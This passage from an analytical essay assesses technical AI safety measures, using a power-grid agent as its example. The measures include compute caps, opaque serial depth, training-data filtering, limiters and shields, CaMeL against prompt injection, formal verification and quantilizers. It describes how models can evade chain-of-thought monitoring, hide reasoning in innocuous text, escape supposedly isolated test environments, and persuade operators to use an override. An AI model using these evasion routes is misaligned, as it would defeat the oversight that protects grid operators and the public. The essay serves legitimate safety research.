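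Controlling the use of trained models would be even harder. Barnett writes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, small enough for a portable drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy has been deleted. This difficulty is the best argument for a cap on training, despite the cap's weaknesses. Governments can look for a large training run while it is happening, but once a dangerous model exists, they may have to look for a few chips anywhere in the world.

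### Compute as a poor proxy for danger

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Existing models support Hooker's point. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but it does much better on a broad test of knowledge. A cap on training compute treats the two as equally dangerous, so it uses the wrong measure. Bengio and colleagues describe the growing role of post-training and run-time computation, which further weakens the connection between training compute and capability. A cap also restricts harmless models, so the draft treaty has to make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

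Scher and colleagues accept much of this but argue that the alternatives are worse, because a limit on ability requires someone to predict or measure ability reliably. They also partly address the changing relationship between computing power and ability. Under their proposal, inspectors would test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and lower the cap if these became more capable. If this year's models at 10²³ FLOP matched last year's at 10²⁴, for instance, the inspectors would know that the margin had shrunk about tenfold.

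This would work for gradual progress with approved methods. It would not reveal a better method somebody was using in secret, and it depends on tests that find everything a model can do. The inspectors would also not know how much margin they had left, because they would still not know how much compute a dangerous model needs.

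## Limits on ability built in through design and training data

A cap on training compute limits a model's ability only indirectly. A developer can also try to limit ability through the model's design and training. Success would support an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it cannot cause the harm, however anyone uses it. Such an argument needs a capability ceiling, a level of ability that the system supposedly cannot exceed. Evaluators sometimes infer ceilings from test scores, but a ceiling can also follow from the network's design, gaps in its training data, or training in a single domain.

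### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so the number of sequential steps is almost the same for a ten-word question as for a hundred-page one.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a threshold circuit can reproduce anything a transformer computes in a single pass. Each gate in such a circuit checks whether at least a set number of its inputs are on. The circuit may get wider as the input gets longer, but not deeper. The proof assumes that the precision of the model's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything relied on unlimited precision.

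The problems that these circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. Many problems probably lie outside it, including working out what follows from a list of if-then rules, such as "if lines 3 and 8 are out, line 12 trips". The obvious method applies one rule after another, and nobody has found a way to compress every such chain into a fixed number of steps.

The exclusion is only probable because it depends on a conjecture. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists as an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The theorem also concerns exact answers, so it doesn't exclude a model that is right 99% of the time.

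Most importantly, the theorem applies only to long enough inputs. Suppose someone shuffles five cups repeatedly, and the model has to give their final order. Under a similar conjecture, no single-pass transformer can do this for every number of shuffles. But a model could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then pair up the results, and so on, so that 1,000 shuffles take only ten rounds. If each layer performed one round, 60 layers could handle 2⁶⁰ shuffles, or about 10¹⁸, far more than any model can read.

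### Why writing out steps removes the limit

The theorem also assumes that the model answers immediately. Current models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and read them back before answering. In the cups example, the model can write down the order after each shuffle, so each pass has to handle only one shuffle.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps for an input of *n* tokens. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of *n*, the model gains little. With about *n* steps, it can keep track of any system with a fixed number of states, such as the cups. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of *n*, the model can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

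In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To find out what is on the tape at the current position, the transformer adds up the recorded moves, looks back to the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol.

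The construction needs a slightly modified network, and it shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. But anyone arguing that a model lacks an ability can't assume that training will never find them. A long enough chain of thought removes the limit set by the network's design.

### Opaque serial depth

The remaining limit is on how much reasoning a model can do without writing anything down. If a harmful plan takes a long chain of reasoning, the model has to write part of it out, where a person or a monitoring program can read it.

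*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind, 2026) quantifies this idea as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable steps. The paper describes the model as a circuit of simple operations, each on one or two numbers, and counts the operations on the longest path between readable tokens. Adding 1,024 numbers has a depth of 10, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the 512 sums in pairs, and so on. The true depth is that of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that does the same job. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound.

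For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion weights to 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. Text length has little effect on the bounds, since doubling it adds only 20 to the larger one.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow each operation to be any function of two 32-bit numbers, which reduces the measured depth of the smallest Gemma model to 1,954. Depths are therefore useful only for comparing models measured in the same way. By their measure, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. They expect the depth of ordinary transformers to double only every three to four years, even if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

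The depth measure can overstate a model's capacity for hidden planning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a routine that repeatedly rescales groups of 16 numbers adds 12,200 to the depth, although it clearly can't support such planning.

An upper bound that is too high is still valid, and a developer can calculate it before training begins. But it doesn't give a safety margin, because nobody knows how much depth a dangerous plan requires. Some harmful acts need very little. For example, the grid agent might mislead a tired operator with one false sentence about an alarm.

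People may also not understand the text. Sheffield and colleagues generally count a token as readable if the model first learned to use it by imitating material that people can understand. It still counts if later training turns the chain of thought into gibberish, because they wanted a measure that developers could apply before training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer can in principle hide its reasoning in ordinary-looking text in a way no monitor can detect.

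### Designs that allow longer hidden reasoning

A looped transformer runs its input through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Looping through the whole network four times makes the model about four times as deep. Other designs feed the model's internal state, instead of a token, back in as the next input. If the smallest Gemma model took 1,000 steps of this kind, its depth would rise from 1,954 to about two million.

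These designs can avoid text without sacrificing ability. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations.

Looping may already be in use. In September, Fortune (2026) described reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", a form of looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous best models, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. Raschka argues that looping does not by itself suppress visible reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model would also do more computation between tokens.

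OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade chain-of-thought monitoring when testers instructed them to. It saw no sign of reasoning concealed in unrelated text, and suggested that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is consistent with the models' hidden depth still being limited, but the depth argument offers no protection on those tasks.

Outsiders can't easily tell when this ceiling has changed. The public learned about the reported change to Astra from journalists. Sheffield and colleagues want companies to publish the depth of their models.

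### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. Most earlier methods tried to suppress such knowledge after the model had learned it, and attackers could usually undo them with a few hundred steps of further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed the dangerous material from the data before training.

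The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on all the text. For the others, a program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. A milder version used a second program to check the flagged documents in the final stage, and removed only 4.96% of all the documents in that stage.

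O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to dangerous knowledge. The standard test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four answers. They dropped the questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. They showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

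The limit also held when O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had tried to remove. The models resisted acquiring the knowledge for more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards.

However, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the original training text, and each attack took just 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much, but think suitable text may be harder to obtain than computing power. The dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to produce. They also note that a stronger attack might succeed, so the experiment does not set an upper bound on what retraining could restore.

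Supplying the missing facts in the prompt was much easier. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well because they could still read and use facts missing from their training data. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences held up when a model was both trained further and given the abstract.

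O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who already has the right document may not need the model. This is less reassuring if a more capable model can find and combine facts from many documents that the person would not have understood.

### Why filtering may work less well for hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text, which need no special knowledge. Hacking may also be difficult to prevent this way.

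In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) places in the three-trillion-weight class. Moonshot said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights, and that it says the model rivals the top US models on coding.

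These two aims conflict because hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a flaw already has many of the skills an attacker needs. Removing everything that could help an attacker would probably also make the model worse at programming.

O'Brien and colleagues also studied only small models, and they list the effect of filtering on larger ones as a question for future work. More capable models may be better at working out what the filter removed.

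### Systems trained in one domain

A program that forecasts electricity demand and was trained only on past demand and weather can't write a message that misleads an operator, because it has never processed a word and its only output is a number of megawatts. This limit doesn't depend on a conjecture or on a filter that catches every dangerous document.

The argument holds only if the developer trains the program from scratch. A general language model adapted for grid work is narrow only in its use, since it keeps most of what it learned from other text. Argonne's GridMind, for example, has a narrow job but uses large language models. The program's inputs and outputs must also be narrow, so that nobody can use it for something else.

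Even then, the limit on ability protects only against harm outside the system's domain. A demand forecaster can still predict too little demand and leave the region short of power. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had reversed the scoring in a narrow drug-design program so that it favoured toxicity. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules predicted to be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX.

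A narrow program can also become part of a general system. Sheffield and colleagues would exempt narrow systems such as image generators from opaque-depth tracking, because developers do not train them for general reasoning. But they would be concerned if training led a general model to reason through "images" that encode arbitrary information.

The grid agent as a whole can't be narrow, because it has to write advice. Engineers could split the job between a narrow program that operates the switches and a language model that only advises. The switching program then couldn't persuade anyone, but its training wouldn't limit which lines it might open.

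### Search tools, memory and retraining

Developers establish these limits for a model on its own, but users often connect it to other software or train it further. The effect of these changes depends on the limit in question.

| Ceiling | What it excludes | Effect of search tools | Effect of added memory | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low opaque depth | Long reasoning without readable steps | None, if the results arrive as text | None for text notes; stored internal states can remove the limit | Ordinary retraining leaves the depth unchanged but can make the text unreadable |
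| Missing knowledge | Recalling facts that the filter removed | Can supply the facts | Can keep the facts for later use | Can restore the facts, given enough suitable text |
| Narrow training | Skills outside the domain | None, if the program can't read the results | None, if the memory holds only data from the domain | Can add skills from other domains |

If a model can read a stored internal state, process it further and store it again, hidden reasoning can continue from one task to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the model's size then gives no bound on its opaque depth. Some experimental designs also update the model's weights during a task, which can carry hidden information forward in a similar way.

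A company that runs a model on its own computers can check which tools and memory it uses and whether anyone has retrained it. Once the company publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, it can no longer check these things.

The grid agent needs some of these additions to do its job. It can't give good advice about an unfamiliar alarm without consulting manuals and reports of past failures. If those documents explain how a series of switching errors can black out a region, removing the same explanation from the training data achieves very little.

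## Formal restrictions on the actions an AI can take

Filtering the training data achieves little if the grid agent can find the removed facts in a manual. Restricting the agent's actions avoids this problem because the restriction can work regardless of the agent's knowledge or goals.

### A limiter on generator settings

Suppose a power plant can safely run at anything from 100 to 400 megawatts. Engineers put a small program called a limiter between the agent and the plant. It clips every setting the agent requests to the safe range:

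setting sent = min(max(request, 100), 400).

If the agent requests 250 megawatts, the plant receives 250. A request for 900 becomes 400, and a request for −50 becomes 100. The engineers can prove that the result always lies in the safe range of 100 to 400, because any lower request is raised to 100 and any higher request is reduced to 400. The proof covers every possible request, so nobody has to examine the agent.

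It also prevents small risks from adding up over half a million decisions a year. If the premises of the proof hold, the chance of a setting outside the range is zero for each decision and therefore for the whole year.

But settings that are safe individually can be dangerous together. Ten such plants can supply between 1,000 and 4,000 megawatts. If demand is 2,500 megawatts and the agent turns every plant up to 400, the surplus is 1,500 megawatts, even though every setting is within its range. So the limiter also has to restrict the total, which requires a reliable measurement of demand.

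Switching power lines is more complicated. Suppose three identical lines share a flow of 1,200 megawatts and each can carry at most 500. If the agent disconnects one, the other two must carry 600 each, which overloads them. At night, when the three lines share only 600 megawatts, disconnecting one is harmless. To judge whether the action is safe, the software needs a model of how the grid responds.

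### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a general scheme for such guarantees. It has three components:

1. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
2. The specification is a precise statement of which effects are acceptable.
3. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and supplies a proof or a bound that others can check.

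For the grid, the world model could be the power-flow equations, and the specification could require that no line carries more than its limit. The verifier would check each command before it took effect. Dalrymple and colleagues do not specify how developers build the AI itself, which can remain a black box.

The result is that if the world behaves in one of the ways the model allows, the system violates the specification with at most a stated probability, which may be zero.

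The model can use a range of possible values instead of a precise prediction. For example, engineers can allow a city's demand in the next minute to be any value within 50 megawatts of the present one, and the verifier then has to check commands against every value in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in the same way. This resembles the use of worst-case values in the physicists' ignition argument and has a similar drawback, since the verifier can approve fewer commands as the model allows more possibilities.

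They also give a simple formula for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, then

chance that the guarantee holds throughout ≥ (1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

With an *ε* of one in a million, this comes to 59% for a year of grid decisions. The proof does not rule out a collapse in the other 41%, but the chance of one is lower than that, because a wrong model does not always lead to a dangerous command.

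Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking during operation whether the world model still fits the sensor data. If it doesn't, a simpler and more trustworthy backup controller should take over. Switching the AI off without a backup could be dangerous if it is controlling a power grid or a moving car.

### Shields in reinforcement learning

Researchers have built small working versions of this scheme for systems trained by reinforcement learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced a shield that either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces the learner's choice only if it is unsafe.

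A shield has to block actions that would make a disaster unavoidable, even if the disaster itself would come much later. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance by treating safety as a game against the environment. The shield must keep the system out of unsafe states and out of any state from which the environment could force it into an unsafe one.

For example, suppose a reserve plant takes ten minutes to start and demand rises by at most 40 megawatts a minute. Demand can then rise by 400 megawatts while the plant is starting, so the shield has to start it before spare capacity falls below 400 megawatts. If a heatwave makes demand rise by 60 megawatts a minute, that spare capacity can run out in less than seven minutes. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption about how fast demand can rise would be false.

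The model of the environment must therefore allow for everything the real environment can do. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers strict guarantees for environments that involve chance, but only if the designer knows the relevant probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues drop this requirement in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They try every action in every state many times in a simulator and calculate a range for each probability. Their shield assumes the worst values within those ranges.

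In three simulated environments, including a version of Pacman, shields that use a single best estimate of each probability often missed the required level of safety when they had few or moderately many samples. Robust shields, which use a range for each probability, met it. When there were too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement, so the method failed visibly before anyone relied on it.

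The guarantee had a confidence level of 95% in these experiments, so the true probabilities may lie outside the calculated ranges up to 5% of the time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that no number of samples can prove that an event is impossible, so they have to assume either that they know which events can occur or that every possible event has at least some minimum probability. This is a serious limitation for catastrophes, which may depend on an event that nobody has ever seen.

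The method also needs samples for every state. A grid with 1,000 lines, each open or closed, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) states, so engineers would have to simplify the model and show that they had left out nothing important.

### A shield that failed on a simulated grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a simpler kind of shield on simulated power grids. Before each action takes effect, the shield simulates the grid one step ahead. If the action would load any line to more than 98% of its limit, the shield cancels it and takes no other action.

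Malik disconnected a line in a small grid and measured how many of 200 time steps the grid survived.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak load, as a multiple of the line limit |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller, no shield | 50 | 1.21 |
| Learned controller with shield | 158 | 1.14 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 0.85 |

The shield helped a lot, but the ordinary controller still overloaded lines in a typical run. The two-level controller, which chooses among broader goals, did much better and needed the shield only about once in four runs. These are averages over 20 simulated runs, so they can't show that even the best version is safe.

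Malik describes the limit on line loads as a hard constraint, yet the shielded controller broke it, probably because the shield checks only one step ahead and treats doing nothing as safe. After a line fails, the remaining lines may overload unless somebody acts. A shield of the kind Alshiekh and colleagues describe would have kept the grid in states where it could survive losing a line, provided the shield's model included such losses.

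### Rules for an agent's tools

The grid agent also reads documents and sends messages, so an attacker could plant instructions in a maintenance report. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, a system that limits what such instructions can do.

CaMeL uses two language models. The first receives the user's request but none of the untrusted documents, and it writes a short program of the steps to take. The second extracts information from the documents but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and applies fixed rules about which data may go to which tool.

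Suppose an operator asks the agent to find the repair request for line 12 and email the approval to the contractor named in it. The first model writes a program that finds the request, extracts the address and sends the email. If the request contains a hidden instruction to open line 8, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no step that opens a line. An attacker could still insert a false address, but the software tracks that the address came from an untrusted document, so a rule can block the email or require the operator's approval.

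On AgentDojo, a set of office-type tasks for testing agents against planted instructions, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. This drop of seven percentage points is modest, given that the guarantee rules out a whole class of attacks.

However, CaMeL's guarantee covers only what the agent does with its tools, not whether its text is true. If the repair request falsely states that line 12 is already out of service, the agent may repeat this to the operator. The guarantee also depends on the first model being trustworthy. If that model had a harmful goal, it could write a harmful program, and only the rules for individual tools could stop it.

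### The undecidability objection

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021) that reliable containment is impossible in principle. Their argument builds on Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will ever stop.

No checker can always determine whether running a program would harm people. For any harmless program, we can write a new one that runs it and then, if it ever stops, does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if the original stops, so a checker that always worked could be used to determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

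Rice's theorem generalises this to any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No checker can correctly determine for every program whether it has such a property.

The objection only rules out an algorithm that answers correctly for every program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that Turing's result doesn't rule out an algorithm that answers for some programs. A cautious checker can approve the programs it can verify and reject all others, including some harmless ones. People can then run only the approved programs.

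Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) develop this answer in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Developers can start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They can also add a filter that checks each output and replaces unacceptable ones, as the limiter does with generator settings.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this answer and rejected it. They argue that a superintelligent system would have to be able to run any program and take in the state of the whole world, so methods that work only for restricted programs would be useless. This objection would be strong if the verifier had to analyse the agent, but a limiter checks only the number the agent outputs, so the agent can be any program. The agent can also be unpredictable, as *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent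 solution* argues any sufficiently powerful AI must be, because the engineers don't need to know which setting it will request.

A filter needs an output to check. If the agent never finishes calculating, the plant receives no command, so engineers have to set a time limit and choose a default command. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent that calls a model in a loop may never stop, even if every call finishes. They want such systems to be guaranteed to reach a final state.

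That would not suit a grid controller, which has to keep working. Engineers can instead prove that if the grid is in a safe state, the next permitted command keeps it in one. By induction, the grid then stays safe for any number of commands. But this works only if a safe command always exists. Melo and colleagues assume that every input has at least one acceptable output, and a badly overloaded grid may have no safe command.

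### What AI-written proofs have changed

Until recently, the main obstacle to formal verification was the labor of writing proofs. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, needed about 20 person-years to prove that roughly 8,700 lines of code were correct. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

Verification can be worth the effort. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes a US military research programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter.

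AI is well suited to this work because nobody has to trust it. A proof is hard to find but easy to check, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that the checking program can be a few hundred lines long. A sound checker rejects an invalid proof, whether the AI made a mistake or tried to deceive. AI systems have also become much better at mathematics, so a lack of mathematical skill is less and less likely to prevent people from verifying software.

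This progress changed the course of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 with the aim of building a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI's output through only after verifying it. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications among the intended uses.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the cancelled work to tools for writing and checking proofs.

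By May 2026, Ammann had taken over as director and thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. The programme now concentrates first on cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027, and its main demonstrations are still to come. Dalrymple's favoured candidate was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and other infrastructure. This would protect a grid from intruders, but it wouldn't restrict an AI that already had permission to operate the switches.

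Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. An AI asked for a controller that provably never overloads a power line could supply one that disconnects every customer, and the proof would still be correct.

### Whether the proof matches the world

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check its software for certain internal faults, but the proof did not cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

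Dickson considers the most serious AI threats far too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, researchers might have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, the most advanced simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimates that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

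One reader replied that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. One of their examples is a machine that provably can't synthesise listed pathogens, and proving this requires comparing sequences rather than simulating a body. The reply is fair, but this narrower guarantee doesn't cover a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a broader system that would keep the risk of harmful applications below a set bound, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that system.

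Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because critics can test an assumption once it is written down.

Their other reply is less convincing. They argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But an agent that corrects its course as it goes could make the grid collapse without having an accurate model of it, whereas the verifier needs an accurate model in advance.

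Dickson's objection is weaker for the agent's commands than for biology. The equations for power flow have already been tested, and engineers can add generous allowances for errors in demand and line limits. They still have to check that the equipment matches the description in the proof.

Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, with no hidden access and no manufacturing faults. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in their hardware. Suppose the limiter's memory stores the upper limit of 400 as the binary number 0110010000. If the first digit flips to 1, the limit becomes 912, and the limiter allows a request for 900 megawatts. Engineers can guard against this by storing and comparing several copies of the limit, but only if they anticipate the problem.

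The proof also assumes that the agent has no other way to reach the grid. In 2026, several AI companies found that test environments they had thought isolated were not.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It warns that a company may update its model without notice, so the model in use may no longer be the one that was assessed. This common problem would invalidate a proof about the model's weights but not the proof about the limiter, which does not refer to the model.

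### Advice to human operators

Advice is hard to restrict because no known formal rule separates safe messages from unsafe ones. The number of possible messages, 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ for 1,000 words drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, would not by itself make it hard. A 64-bit generator setting has about 18 billion billion possible values, but the limiter can check any of them with two comparisons because the safe values lie between two known numbers.

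The safety of a message also depends on facts outside it. "Line 12 can go out of service this afternoon" may be good advice on a mild day but disastrous if line 8 has just failed. Its effect then depends on who reads it, how tired they are and whether they check it.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this difficulty for chatbots. A specification that forbids harmful advice needs a very detailed model of the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read a model's beliefs. They could also use a measurable stand-in for harm, such as a list of forbidden phrases, but a capable system pursuing another goal may then find harmful messages that contain none of those phrases.

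Engineers could restrict the advice to a fixed set of forms. If the agent can choose from only 200 standard sentences, each naming one of 1,000 lines and one of 48 half-hour periods, there are 9.6 million possible messages. Software could check each one against a power-flow calculation before the operator sees it, and block the sentence about line 12 if line 8 is out. But a standard sentence is least likely to help when an alarm is unfamiliar, which is when operators most need advice.

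Another option is to leave the advice unrestricted and check what the operators do with it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can sometimes specify safety for a whole system even if they can't for one component. If operators' commands pass through the same limiter as the agent's, a misleading message can't lead to a command that the limiter forbids. But the message could still persuade a repair crew to open a switch by hand, which the limiter can't block.

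This option also takes away the operators' power to overrule the limiter. In an emergency that its designers did not foresee, the limiter may block the command that would save the grid. If the operators keep an override for such cases, the agent can try to persuade them to use it.

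## Bounds on how far an AI may depart from a trusted baseline

No formal rule separates safe advice from disastrous advice, but experienced operators advise one another every day, and their advice very rarely leads a colleague to collapse the grid. Engineers could use this record without defining a harmful message. They would choose a trusted baseline, a source of decisions whose risk people already accept, and keep the AI close to it. If the baseline rarely causes a disaster, an agent that stays close enough can't cause one much more often, though the strength of this guarantee depends on how engineers define "close".

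### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, formalised the idea in a 2016 workshop paper, summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Her quantilizer ranks the baseline's possible actions by how well they serve the agent's goal, then picks one at random from the best fraction *q*. If *q* is 0.01, the grid agent picks from the top 1% of the actions the human operators might take.

Suppose the baseline takes action *a* with probability *b*(*a*), and the action has a hidden cost *c*(*a*). The quantilizer takes each action in the best fraction with probability *b*(*a*)/*q* and never takes the others. Therefore

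expected cost = sum over the best actions of *b*(*a*)/*q* × *c*(*a*) ≤ 1/*q* × sum over all actions of *b*(*a*) × *c*(*a*).

The last sum is the baseline's expected cost, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times as high. If a collapse has a cost of 1 and every other outcome has a cost of 0, the same inequality bounds the probability of a collapse.

The proof works only if costs are never negative, as *When to use quantilization* states. If costs could be negative, large hidden benefits could cancel out large hidden costs and make the baseline look harmless on average, yet the quantilizer might pick only the costly actions.

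The bound covers the worst case, in which every disastrous action ranks among the best. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to choosing from a heap of apples, one of them rotten. A random choice from 1,000 apples is rotten one time in 1,000. Choosing at random from the ten best-looking apples raises this to at most one in ten, 100 times the original risk. Always taking the best-looking apple would yield the rotten one every time if it looked best. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep the risk this low.

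Now suppose each decision by the human operators has a 10⁻⁹ chance of causing a collapse, although a figure that small would be hard to establish. With 525,600 decisions a year, the bounds are:

| Fraction *q* | Bound per decision | Bound per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the operators themselves) | 10⁻⁹ | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | 5% |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 53% |
| 0.0001 | 10⁻⁵ | None, because the sum exceeds 100% |

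A 5% annual chance of losing power for months is far too high. With *q* = 0.01, the bound falls below one in a million a year only if the operators' own risk is below 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ per decision. Demski and Garrabrant describe the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

### Normal steps in an abnormal sequence

The 5% figure also assumes that the operators' risk is at most 10⁻⁹ in every situation the agent can bring about, not just in those that operators usually face.

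Suppose operators raise the region's output by 50 megawatts in about one minute out of 100. An agent that does so once is behaving normally. If it does so forty times in a row, the probability that operators would have done the same is about 10⁻⁸⁰, assuming their decisions are independent. By then the grid may be in a state that no operator has ever handled, where even a careful person's next decision has a 10% chance of causing a collapse. Multiplying that chance by 100 gives a bound above 100%, which rules nothing out.

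Engineers could instead apply the quantilizer to whole years of operation. The operators' annual risk is 0.05%, so the bound for *q* = 0.01 is again 5%, but it now also covers dangerous sequences of actions, because few of the baseline's years contain them. However, the agent becomes much less useful. It does about as well as the best of 100 years of human operation, whereas the minute-by-minute version makes a similar selection half a million times a year.

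MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but only by assuming that the costs are independent. Steps that are dangerous only in combination would probably violate this assumption.

The agent could also depart from the baseline by handing its job to another program. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid this if such delegation is bizarre under the baseline. But grid engineers do sometimes replace their control software, and Demski and Garrabrant see no special reason for a quantilizer to preserve its own method in the systems it builds.

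### The KL penalty used to train language models

Developers of language models already use a looser measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each action, one divides the agent's probability by the baseline's and takes the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, and is measured in nats. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 makes each of its actions 100 times as likely as the baseline does, so its divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

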